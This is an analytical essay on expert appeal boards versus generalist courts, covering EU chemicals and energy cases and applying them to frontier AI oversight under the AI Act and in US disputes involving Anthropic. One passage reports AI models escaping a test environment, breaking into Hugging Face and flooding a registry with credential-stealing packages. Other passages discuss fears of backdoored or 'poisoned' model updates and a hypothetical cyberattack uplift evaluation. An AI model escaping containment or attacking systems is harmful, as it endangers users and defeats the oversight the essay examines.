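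More recent cases have not been quicker. According to the ECHA Board of Appeal, BASF's appeal over its tonnage, which challenged a November 2022 decision, ended in August 2024. LANXESS appealed in 2024, so it waited at least 16 months. Appeals at the European Patent Office can last longer still, but the number pending for more than two years fell from 4,208 at the end of 2020 to 234 at the end of 2025.

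Several things slow ECHA's board down. An average notice of appeal runs to more than 500 pages with its annexes, and other companies, animal welfare groups and national authorities often ask to intervene. No law sets a deadline for the ruling.

The delay matters because an appeal suspends the contested decision. During the appeal, the company keeps selling the substance and puts off paying for the tests. Führ and colleagues point out that this gives it an advantage over competitors who have already supplied their data. Authorities also have to wait for results that might justify stricter controls, as do businesses that use the chemical and need to protect their workers.

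One case shows how long a gap in the data can last. In November 2013, ECHA sent a company a draft decision requiring a study of effects on unborn animals. The company tried to fill the gap with other evidence, ECHA rejected it, and the company appealed in February 2019. The board dismissed the appeal in October 2020, almost seven years after the draft. The appeal took only about 20 months of that time, and more than five years had passed before it was filed.

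The suspension also prevents needless tests fairly often, since appellants win about half of the appeals the board decides. This benefit is smaller when ECHA loses on procedural grounds, because it may then order the same tests again.

### Three proposals for a faster procedure

Führ and colleagues consider three changes. Germany had a stake in the subject because it had lost most of its court challenge to the benpat ruling two years earlier. Its environment ministry funded the project.

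The mildest change would be shorter deadlines. A company would have one month to appeal instead of three, ECHA one month to respond instead of two, and the board three months to rule. If the board missed its deadline, the company could sue in the General Court for failure to act. Führ and colleagues argue that companies need less time than REACH allows because they have already seen and commented on a draft. Their argument is reasonable for the notice of appeal, but a three-month limit on rulings looks unrealistic for a board that has needed more than a year on average. Parties whose cases ran late would also end up before a court that examines the science less closely.

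Their preferred change is to end the automatic suspension and let the board decide in each case whether to suspend the order. They base this partly on how REACH handles challenges. Challenges to orders that the Member State Committee supports unanimously go to the board, while challenges to orders that divide the committee go straight to court, and those orders stay in force unless the court suspends them. As a result, orders that divided the experts take effect sooner than those they all supported.

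The weakness of this proposal is that the board might use its discretion as the courts have used theirs. Führ and colleagues found that, in the cases they reviewed, the EU courts had rejected every request to suspend a testing order, and that animal welfare had never played a decisive role. If the board followed that practice, companies would have to carry out studies under orders that were later overturned. The paper making the proposal responds that the board could give more weight to animal welfare than the courts have. But the board would then have to assess the merits of many cases twice, first provisionally and then in full, which would use up some of the time saved. Keeping the automatic suspension for animal tests and ending it for other requests would avoid part of this problem.

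The third proposal is to narrow the review. The legislature could make the board's composition more like that of the courts, and the board could replace ECHA's decision only in simple cases and send the rest back to ECHA. Führ and colleagues doubt that one technically qualified member can keep up with several hundred ECHA experts, and they acknowledge that this proposal would change the board's function more than the others.

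The Court of Justice's ruling in *Aquind*, two years after their report, makes narrower review harder to defend. The legislature could reword a regulation, but the Court also relied on effective judicial protection, a fundamental right that an ordinary amendment to REACH could not simply remove. If the board stopped examining the science closely, the General Court might have to examine it more closely itself.

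## Do expert reviewers examine technical reasons better than generalist courts?

A reviewer can miss an error in an agency's decision, or find an error that is not there. Suppose that a court and an expert board each review the same 100 decisions, 30 of which contain a scientific error. The court finds 9 of the errors and wrongly annuls 2 sound decisions. The board finds 20 but wrongly annuls 10. The court has made 23 mistakes and the board 20, but the two kinds of mistake do different harm. A missed error may force a company to run an unnecessary study, while a wrongful annulment may leave a dangerous substance untested. With these invented numbers, the board does less harm overall only if a wrongful annulment is less than about 1.4 times as harmful as a missed error. A manufacturer and an environmental group would probably disagree about that ratio.

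A good reviewer should also decide quickly, treat similar cases alike, make the agency explain its decisions and give the losing side some reason to accept the result. Boards and courts have different strengths on these criteria. A board that hears only chemicals appeals can keep chemicals decisions consistent, while the General Court has to keep the law consistent across everything the EU regulates.

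### What expertise adds

Scholten, in *EU Shared Administration and the Role of the Boards of Appeal*, suggests that the boards' main value may be that they combine technical and legal expertise in one review, which can offset the limits the EU courts face. She attributes those limits to the EU's institutional balance. On this account, even judges with technical expertise would have to hold back. Krajewski, in *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles*, raises the possibility that such constitutional reasons merely rationalise a more practical one, that judges know too little about the subject.

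He explains what judges lack by borrowing a comparison from the philosopher Susan Haack, who likens judging a scientific claim to checking a crossword entry. A good entry fits both its clue and the words that cross it. Judges get evidence from the parties, which corresponds to the clues, but they have almost none of the background knowledge that corresponds to the crossing words. They can check an agency's reasoning for contradictions, but reasoning without contradictions can still be wrong.

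Much of the missing knowledge is tacit, meaning that scientists use it but can't fully write it down. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue that people can learn to judge work they could not do themselves, as a connoisseur judges paintings, but only through regular contact with those who do it. Krajewski points out that EU judges get little such contact. They speak only to lawyers at hearings and do not appoint experts, although their rules allow it. A judge who appointed one would still have to judge the parties' criticisms of that expert, perhaps by appointing another. Reserving some posts for specialist judges would be difficult, because member states nominate the judges and might disagree over which state gets which field. At ECHA, by contrast, the parties' scientists speak at the board's hearings.

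The board has sometimes used this advantage to weigh evidence itself. In the appeal over aluminium salts, it judged the companies' laboratory studies of genetic damage more reliable than those ECHA had used, which departed from international guidelines and were incompletely reported. ECHA had noted these faults but had not accounted for them in its assessment. In the benpat case, the companies used a computer model to argue that the substances benpat breaks down into were less persistent than benpat itself. The model predicted what those substances were, inferred their polarity (how unevenly their electric charge is spread), and inferred their persistence from that. The board found this series of inferences too uncertain without further data.

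The General Court handled a dispute about bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, differently. It would have found a manifest error only if ECHA had completely and wrongly disregarded a reliable study that would have made its conclusion implausible. The judges went through ECHA's explanations at length and upheld the decision. Krajewski cannot tell from the judgment whether they assessed the studies or only checked that ECHA had an answer to each objection. He calls merely checking for answers concealed deference, because the length of the judgment would make the review look more thorough than it was. Under informed deference, a reviewer understands both positions, finds both reasonable and openly leaves the choice to the agency.

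The chemical company Chemours lost two disputes with ECHA over similar issues, but learned more from the agency's board of appeal than from the General Court. Before the board, it argued that its substance caused tumours in rodents through a receptor specific to those animals, so the tumours had no bearing on people. The board went through the studies, including some that the company had filed late, and concluded that they did not rule out other causes. It called the matter a scientific disagreement and upheld ECHA's decision. In the other case, the General Court also found for ECHA, but did not indicate whether the company's objection was reasonable.

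This is a fairly good argument for expert review, though the board's wording alone does not prove that its deference was informed. Krajewski classifies the deference in the triclosan ruling as informed, but the board repeated ECHA's doubtful sentence about rats and humans in that ruling without comment.

A court that lacks technical knowledge can also be too strict. In a case about a tar product, the EU had calculated the danger to aquatic life by adding up the hazards of the product's components. The General Court found a manifest error because the calculation ignored how little the product as a whole dissolves in water, and the Court of Justice agreed. The legal scholar G. C. Leonelli objected that the only alternative method would have underestimated the danger, so the EU may have been choosing between two imperfect methods rather than overlooking solubility. A later General Court judgment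 assumed that the EU's method could have taken solubility into account. Krajewski leaves the question open because answering it would take specialist knowledge.

Proponents also value some boards' power to correct a decision instead of only annulling it. According to Krajewski, ECHA's board generally does not use this power, because the agency usually has to investigate further after an annulment. The benpat ruling was an exception.

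### What counts against the boards

Judges can resolve many technical disputes without a scientist. In 2023, the European Parliament persuaded the Court of Justice that the Commission should not have authorised certain uses of chromium trioxide, a dangerous chemical. ECHA's scientific committees had acknowledged so many gaps in the applicant's data that the Commission could not properly conclude that the legal conditions were met. The judges only had to compare the committees' opinions with the Commission's conclusion. Some scholars argue that judges can do the same in other cases, because scientific reasoning is a refined form of everyday reasoning and judges can test whether it is coherent.

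A common objection to boards of appeal is that they are too close to their agencies, and the case of ACER shows that formal safeguards against this have limits. Pander Maat and Scholten report that the Commission considered the independence of ACER's board "highly vulnerable" when part of its money came directly from the agency's budget. Since 2019 the board has had its own budget line, and it is one of only three of the nine review bodies they compared that have any guarantee of funding. The board's ruling on electricity costs, discussed below, came two years after that reform.

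Members can also share the agency's outlook without being pressured. If scientists acquire tacit knowledge by working among other scientists, they probably acquire the same habits and assumptions too. The toxicologist on the board may not think to question an assumption that every toxicologist makes, whereas a lawyer may ask why anyone should accept it. Krajewski thinks agencies should spell out such assumptions, and an outsider may be better at noticing when they have not. Recruiting members from universities or other industries would reduce this problem, but those members might know less about the tests in dispute.

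Tacit knowledge also causes difficulty when the board writes its ruling. A member may rightly distrust a study but be unable to explain why in terms the parties can test. A ruling based on that instinct could be correct, yet the General Court might be unable to review it. The more a board's advantage depends on knowledge it cannot put into words, the harder it is to check that the board used that knowledge.

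The boards are also small. Krajewski doubts that even specialised adjudicators with fact-finding powers could match an agency's experts in a field as broad as chemicals or AI. Most boards meet only when there is an appeal, which makes it hard for them to build up knowledge between cases. ECHA's board is permanent, but it does not use its power to commission expert opinions, because it wants to avoid repeating the agency's work and prolonging the case.

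### Uncertainty that no reviewer can remove

Krajewski's earlier study of cases decided between 2014 and 2018, *Judicial and Extra-Judicial Review* (2020), concluded that neither the EU courts nor the boards can fully and independently check an agency's science. Agencies often have to decide before the data are complete or the methods are settled. A reviewer's scrutiny is then limited by how well the applicant can prove its scientific claims against the agency's. Seeking certainty therefore favours the side without the burden of proof, which in an appeal is usually the agency.

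It also matters who can afford to bring evidence. Three environmental organisations challenged the Commission's refusal to reconsider its authorisation of a genetically modified soybean, mostly by pointing to weaknesses in the existing safety assessment. The European Food Safety Authority had found statistically significant differences between the modified plant and its natural counterpart in only 9 of 334 comparisons. The General Court called some of the Commission's replies "very succinct" but found no manifest error, because the organisations had not raised serious enough doubts.

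A statistician could have told the judges that 9 significant differences in 334 comparisons are not in themselves a sign of danger, because chance alone would produce about 17 if the comparisons used the conventional 5% threshold. The figure does not prove safety either, since a small study can miss a real effect. Judges can follow this point once someone explains it, but an expert panel is more likely to raise it unprompted.

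Krajewski suggests letting reviewers investigate further when a poorly funded party raises a reasonable doubt without fully proving its case. A board would be better placed than a court to decide which doubts are worth investigating. At ECHA, however, the chemical industry brings the appeals, so the board mostly looks for errors that burden companies. A decision that demands too little of companies will normally not reach the board, so its members' expertise can't correct it.

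Oosterhuis (2023), in *The rise of complex decision-making in the European Union*, proposes that how strictly a board reviews an agency should depend on whether the uncertainty is known, unknown or unknowable. The more experts agree on a subject, the more strictly the board can review the agency. Where there is more uncertainty, the board should give the agency more discretion, but it should still use its expertise to establish where the uncertainty begins and ends.

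Chemicals may illustrate this. The measurement error of a standard laboratory test is a known uncertainty, so a board can check whether the agency allowed for it correctly. It was unknown in 2017 whether a laboratory could identify benpat's breakdown products at very low concentrations, but someone could have found out by trying. The effect of a small dose over a human lifetime may be practically unknowable, because nobody could run the experiment. A board can still ask whether the agency has been honest about the gap and whether its cautious assumption is reasonable.

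The distinction is useful because an expert panel can apply it even when it cannot say who is right. An agency has an incentive to call a question uncertain because it then receives more deference, and a generalist court can rarely tell whether the label is justified. However, the distinction relies on agreement among experts, and a whole field can share a mistaken assumption. A board from the same field would then review the agency strictly against the wrong benchmark.

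### The electricity cost-sharing case

Thirteen countries' arrangements for sharing electricity costs depended on a ruling by ACER's board of appeal, which the General Court annulled on 25 September 2024. The case is a strong counter-example to the claim that experts examine technical reasons better than generalist courts, because the board had the relevant expertise and a legal duty to use it.

The dispute arises because electricity doesn't flow the way Europeans trade it. The market is divided into bidding zones, and traders within a zone can deal with each other as if the grid had no bottlenecks. But the power spreads over every available path. Electricity sold from one end of Germany to the other may partly travel through neighbouring grids, which engineers call a loop flow. When lines become congested, grid operators pay some power plants to produce more and others less, or arrange trades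 in the opposite direction. These remedies are expensive, and EU law requires the operators to share the cost.

The operators in the "Core" region, from France to Romania, submitted a sharing method in March 2019, ten months late. The national regulators could not agree on it within a year, so ACER took over and adopted a method in November 2020. Several operators and regulators appealed, and the board dismissed all the appeals on 28 May 2021. Two regulators and four grid companies then sued.

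One challenge concerned how to divide the total flow on a line into components such as internal flows and loop flows, since only the total can be measured. ACER used a method called power flow colouring. TenneT, which runs the Dutch grid and part of the German one, argued that this method ignored physics. Power takes the electrically shortest route, whatever the zone borders, but according to TenneT the method recognises an exchange between two zones only if the first is a net exporter and the second a net importer. If a wind farm supplied a factory just across the border while its own zone was a net importer, the method would attribute the wind farm's power to customers at home and could report loop flows that did not exist. TenneT would then have to pay for congestion it had not caused.

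The fullest account of what the board did with this argument is in the General Court's *TenneT TSO and TenneT TSO v ACER* (2024). The board had spent about 150 paragraphs on the subject. The judges traced its statements back through the cross-references and found little underneath:

| What the board wrote | What the court found |
|---|---|
| Various valid methods of dividing flows exist | The earlier passages showed only that various methods exist, not that they are valid |
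| The method uses a standard technique from the calculation of grid capacity | TenneT had objected that the technique suited that purpose and not this one |
| A rival method was not appropriate | This did not answer the criticism of the method ACER chose |
| Electrical distance can be "fully" applied only in a different market design | This did not show that ACER could ignore it altogether |
| The method does not rest on fictitious flows | Nothing before this conclusion explained it |

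The court concluded that the board had created "the appearance of detailed reasoning" without genuinely responding. This is close to the concealed deference that Krajewski suspects in generalist judgments, except that here the experts wrote the long text and the generalist judges recognised that it lacked a real response.

The General Court raised the issue of inadequate reasons itself, as it must when they prevent it from reviewing a decision, although TenneT had not framed its complaint that way. It linked the issue to *Aquind*, because a board that must review ACER's assessments fully must also give reasons that let a court check whether it did. The judges accepted that TenneT knew the subject well and might need less explanation. But the company had made the same objection at every stage, which suggested that nobody had ever told it why it was wrong.

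The other main ground concerned the threshold below which operators do not pay for the loop flows they cause. The law requires an analysis, for each border between zones, of how much loop flow would occur without persistent congestion. The operators had not done this analysis, and ACER concluded that it lacked the time, resources and expertise to do it. ACER instead asked the operators for estimates. Some did not reply, and the others answered 3, 5, 10 and more than 10%. ACER settled on 10% of each line's capacity as a kind of average and divided it equally among the zones causing loop flows on the line, whatever their size or the layout of their grids. On a 1,000-megawatt line, two such zones would each get a free allowance of 50 megawatts, and four would each get 25.

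ACER's board of appeal accepted the agency's temporary threshold as rigorously analysed and necessary to break a deadlock. The court called the threshold a compromise between the operators' opinions and held that an agency cannot depart from the law just because doing so would be effective. ACER and its board had a pragmatic reason to accept the threshold, which was that it let the rest of the scheme go ahead. An expert body may be more inclined than a court to accept a workable number in place of the one the law requires.

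*Electricity transmission* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on all six judgments, shows that the finding of inadequate reasons came only in TenneT's case. The General Court also upheld the board's contested views that the scheme could cover lines inside a zone as well as those crossing a border, and that it could treat loop flows above the threshold as the first cause of congestion, ahead of internal flows.

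The judges also never decided whether power flow colouring reports loop flows that do not exist. More than three years after the board's ruling, TenneT had won in court but still had no answer to that physics question. The board was qualified to answer it, but it had decided the appeals in four months, and the haste may explain some of the poor reasoning. The case is good evidence that generalist judges can notice when a highly technical text leaves a question unanswered, but it does not show that they could have answered it themselves.

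A year later, the General Court annulled another ruling by the same board, this time on how to calculate the capacity available for cross-border trade. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls a decision of ACER* (2025), ACER had made the inclusion of certain internal lines depend on an economic efficiency analysis that the legislation did not provide for. The court had already annulled a board ruling in the same dispute in 2022, and the board had confirmed ACER's decision again in 2023. The judges reached their decision by interpreting the legislation, as they did for most of *Nouryon*. Such annulments are little evidence of how good the boards' scientific work is, because the court rarely examines it closely enough to find an error.

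### What studies of specialised judges can show

Research on other courts gives mixed support to the idea that training and experience improve decisions. In *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (2011), Baye and Wright studied US competition cases from 1996 to 2006 and found that the losing side was less likely to appeal if the judge had received basic training in economics. Decisions involving complex economic evidence drew more appeals, which they took as a sign that some cases are too complicated for generalists.

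Schwartz's *Practice Makes Perfect?* (2008) examined how often the specialised federal appeal court overturned US trial judges' interpretations of patent claims, the sentences that define what an invention covers. Judges who had handled more disputes over claim interpretation were not overturned less often.

Like the boards' reversal rates, neither result measures whether a decision was correct. The comparisons also have confounders. Judges who choose to study economics may differ from those who don't, and experienced patent judges may get harder cases. The training in Baye and Wright's study was also basic, so the study is weak evidence about what a practising toxicologist would add to a panel.

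Sweden's land and environment courts hear disputes closer to safety regulation. Technically trained judges sit alongside lawyers and vote on the outcome, so the expertise is in an independent court instead of the agency. Because such disputes routinely go to these courts, however, there are no comparable cases decided by lawyers alone to measure the technical judges' contribution against.

Safety regulation allows one test that patent and competition law do not, because some orders lead to an experiment. When a board upholds an order to test a chemical, the results later show whether the substance had the suspected property. Researchers could compare these results with those from orders that nobody appealed. The comparison would leave out orders that boards annulled, since the companies usually never ran those tests. A negative result also would not prove the board wrong, because a reasonable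 suspicion can justify a test even if it turns out to be false. Researchers could get a better test by planting known errors in some of the agency's reasons in closed case files, giving the same files to panels with and without scientists, and counting how many errors each panel found and how many it reported where there were none.

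## Who reviews official decisions about frontier AI models now?

No board of appeal hears disputes about frontier AI models in the EU, because no EU agency makes the decisions. The AI Act of 2024 gives that power to the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises the most capable models. Only the Commission enforces the rules for these models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. A developer that disagrees with a decision must go straight to the General Court, which reviews complex technical assessments only for manifest error. American developers also depend on generalist courts, and one of the two main US disputes of 2026 ended in private talks with the government.

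### Decisions under the AI Act

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

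| Decision | What the Commission can do | What a developer can ask the General Court |
|---|---|---|
| Classification (Article 52) | Reject the developer's case for an exception, or designate a model itself | Annul the decision |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model or appoint experts to do so, and demand access to it, including its source code | Probably annul a demand for access; the findings can probably be challenged only with a later decision based on them |
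| Measures (Article 93) | Request compliance or steps to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Annul the request, if the court treats it as binding |
| Fines (Article 101) | Fine up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Annul the fine, or cancel, reduce or increase it |

Article 93 uses the word "request", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine, so the court would probably accept a challenge.

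The Act offers one remedy besides a lawsuit. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and only with detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission "may" then reassess the model. This procedure does little for a developer that thinks the Commission misread a benchmark in the original decision, because that mistake is not new. The chemicals agency's board, by contrast, hears appeals about errors in the original decision.

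Suing does not suspend a Commission decision unless the court grants interim relief. BASF Grenzach failed to get it in the triclosan case and then waited more than two years for a judgment. Developers replace their leading models much faster than that. If the Commission ordered a model off the EU market, a ruling in the developer's favour could easily come after the model had lost most of its value. Some disputes may end earlier, because the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" before it requests a measure, and if the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

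#### Fines

Under Article 101, the EU courts have unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can set the amount themselves. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion, so the maximum fine is €600 million. The Commission finds that the developer poorly tested whether a model could carry out cyberattacks, and fines it €200 million. The General Court could lower the fine to €80 million because the breach was short, or raise it to €300 million.

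The General Court's unlimited jurisdiction probably does not extend to the technical finding. In *Galp Energía España v Commission* (2016), a competition case, the Court of Justice confined that jurisdiction to the amount of the fine. The General Court could therefore change the fine, but it would apply only ordinary review to the Commission's finding that the tests were inadequate, and could not substitute its own view. A withdrawal order might cost the developer far more than the fine, but the court could only annul it or leave it in place.

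#### The scientific panel

The Act creates a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, whom the Commission selects for their knowledge of AI. The panel advises the AI Office on classifying models and helps it develop methods for testing them. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or belongs in the systemic-risk class, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert", which may lead the Commission to designate the model as posing systemic risk or to evaluate it. The Commission can also appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation.

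The panel does not hear appeals, and it would be badly placed to do so because it might have prompted the very designation a developer was contesting.

#### What the courts may have to decide

The Commission has had powers to evaluate models, request measures and fine developers only since 2 August 2026, so judges have had almost no time to rule on how it uses them. The amendments it proposed in November 2025 would give the AI Office more decisions to make, including about AI systems that a company builds on its own model, but they did not include an appeal body.

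Some early disputes may take little scientific expertise to settle. In July 2026, models from the American developer OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office but did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

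The Institute for Law & AI traces the uncertainty about what a developer must report to the definition of a "serious incident", which the legislature wrote for finished AI systems. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, which would leave out many cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but do not bind the courts.

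If the Commission fined a developer for staying silent, the General Court would decide for itself what the definition means, because judges don't defer to the Commission on the interpretation of legislation. A computer scientist on the panel would add little to that question. The manifest error standard would matter if the parties disagreed about, say, whether a model's behaviour in a test showed a systemic risk.

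### The export controls on Fable

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and, as DW reported, Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from its other users, so it shut the models down for everyone.

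HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identifies the legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls 18 days later. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security problems. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

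The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the government relied on verbal evidence and that nobody reported an expert evaluation behind the ban. Another private company had warned about a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, and the public learned of the warning only from the press. Anthropic said that officials had earlier helped test the model and assured the company that it was safe. Cato also objects that developers have no public standard for what makes a model too dangerous, or safe enough, to release.

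In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other government departments had not reviewed the controls and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

These complaints concern procedure and leave open whether the ban was justified. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank hostile to the administration, accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action may have been legitimate. Outsiders can't tell whether it was, because the government published no technical reasons.

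Anthropic would have had a weak case in court. The 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the law under which companies usually challenge federal agencies. A company can still bring constitutional claims or argue that the department exceeded its legal powers, but the second argument rarely works. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company on an export blacklist made that argument and lost. The department's regulations also allow internal appeals of many export decisions to the under secretary who runs the export control bureau. In June 2026, that was Kessler.

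Informal pressure is even harder to review, because a company that gives in to a request has no decision to challenge in court. Two weeks after the ban on Fable, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then released it broadly once officials agreed. The administration finished a "voluntary framework" for such models in August but did not publish it.

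### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The other dispute did reach the courts, and two of them disagreed. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In early March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. Challenges under one law must go to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the designation under the other law in a trial court in California.

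| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Legal definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Less intrusive measures | Nothing showed that the Pentagon had considered any | The Pentagon could choose a "clean break" |
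| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The dispute was about a contract term, not Anthropic's views |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

#### What the California judge examined

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin compared the Pentagon's reasons with its own file. The whole rationale was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. At the EU's chemicals agency, board members cannot hear an appeal against a decision they took part in, whereas here a party to the dispute supplied the technical assessment.

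The memo warned of "backdoors" through which Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found nothing in the file explaining how this would work. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot view, change or switch off a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before use.

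The government then changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he mentioned only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left the Pentagon's loss of trust in the company as the only difference.

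The government asked for the greatest deference on predictions about national security. Lin replied that the designation failed even under maximum deference, because the Pentagon had no articulable basis for expecting sabotage. She also noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Lin did this with methods that the EU courts would recognise, such as checking for missing evidence and contradictions. She did not have to decide whether a developer could hide harmful behaviour in a new model from the Pentagon's tests. The file did not discuss the tests, and Lin noted that many other suppliers could also slip unwanted functions into their updates.

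Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the Pentagon in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

#### What the appeals court accepted

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, on times Claude had refused government users, and on a disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad. In the majority's view, the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would perform when needed.

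Much of the disagreement between the courts comes from the wording of the two laws. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority thought training a model to refuse tasks counts as "manipulating" it, whatever the motive. The majority accepted that the California court had reasonably found no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She would have limited "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts because it appears beside words such as "sabotage". The law firm bulletin warns that the majority's reading could cover ordinary commercial features, such as a software company's ability to cut off a customer who does not pay.

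The courts also approached the facts differently. Lin asked whether the events pointed to sabotage, while the D.C. Circuit needed only a reasonable worry about reliability. The California record covered one of Claude's refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. On the operation abroad, Lin noted that an unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use, that nobody identified any attempt to stop it, and that Anthropic's chief executive had told the Pentagon he had no objection.

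The majority and Lin described the technology differently. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Lin had found as fact that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy for the Pentagon by technical means. Both statements can be true if Anthropic cannot alter a model already in use but could train the next one to refuse more. In that case, the seriousness of the risk depends on how well the Pentagon's tests would detect such refusals before the new model went into service. The judges had to rely on what the parties had submitted, but an AI engineer could have tested both sides' claims on that point.

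The majority deferred most on urgency and on the choice of remedy. When the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation in April, it weighed harm to one company against having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer argued at the May hearing that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude. But the majority accepted that the Pentagon did not have to go through its systems one by one.

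Anthropic could respond only after the designation had taken effect, and its response went to the Pentagon itself. Miller's (2026) *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* reports that the Pentagon upheld its own decision in early June and that Anthropic complained of being told late. According to Anthropic, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority treated the missing procedure as harmless because it would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Lin had rejected a similar argument because Hegseth's determination did not rule out that he would change his mind with fuller information.

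On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The bills in Congress

The Center for American Progress describes two bills newly introduced in Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of the problems with the government's power to restrict models. A law of this kind could have an expert panel review a regulator's decisions before they reach the courts.

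If Congress creates a regulator without a special process for challenging its decisions, developers could normally challenge its final decisions under the APA, as Anthropic did in California. A judge would ask whether the agency had considered the important parts of the problem and whether its explanation fitted the evidence. This is closer to the EU courts' search for manifest error than to the full review by boards of appeal.

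The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to come with disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. It does not ask for technical reviewers. Cato opposes pre-approval of AI models, but it argues that any formal vetting system would have to publish its reasons and allow scientific critique and appeal.

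## Would an expert appeal board review frontier AI decisions better?

An expert board would probably review a decision better than a court when the parties disagree about whether a test worked as the regulator believed. It would add much less when they disagree about which test to use, and many disputes may be of the second kind because the methods for testing AI models are so new.

### A ban based on a cyberattack test

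Suppose a law lets a regulator bar the release of any AI model that gives people without security training substantial help with serious cyberattacks. The regulator has published a threshold for substantial help: an increase of at least 20 percentage points in untrained people's success rate. It gives 80 volunteers two days to break into a copy of a small hospital's computer network. Forty have the internet and the new model, and 18 succeed (45%). The other 40 have only the internet, and four succeed (10%). The gap is 35 points, so the regulator bars the release.

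The result depends partly on how the testers drew out the model's abilities, which evaluators call elicitation. The volunteers used the model through a program, written by the testers, that let it run hacking tools, keep notes and retry a failed step up to 50 times. The testers had also switched off the safeguards that the developer planned to release with the model. The developer appeals and raises four objections:

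- The testers built their program on an earlier copy of the same network, and its instructions list weak points to try first. In 12 of the 18 successful attacks, the model went straight to a listed weakness. Without those 12, the success rate falls to 15% and the gap to 5 points.
- Nobody without training would set up 50 retries. Only 11 of the 18 successes came within five tries, which would make the gap 17.5 points.
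- The released product would have had safeguards, so the regulator tested something that the public could never have used.
- Two months after the ban, another company released a similar model that anyone can download. When the comparison group uses that model, 14 of 40 succeed, and the gap shrinks to 10 points.

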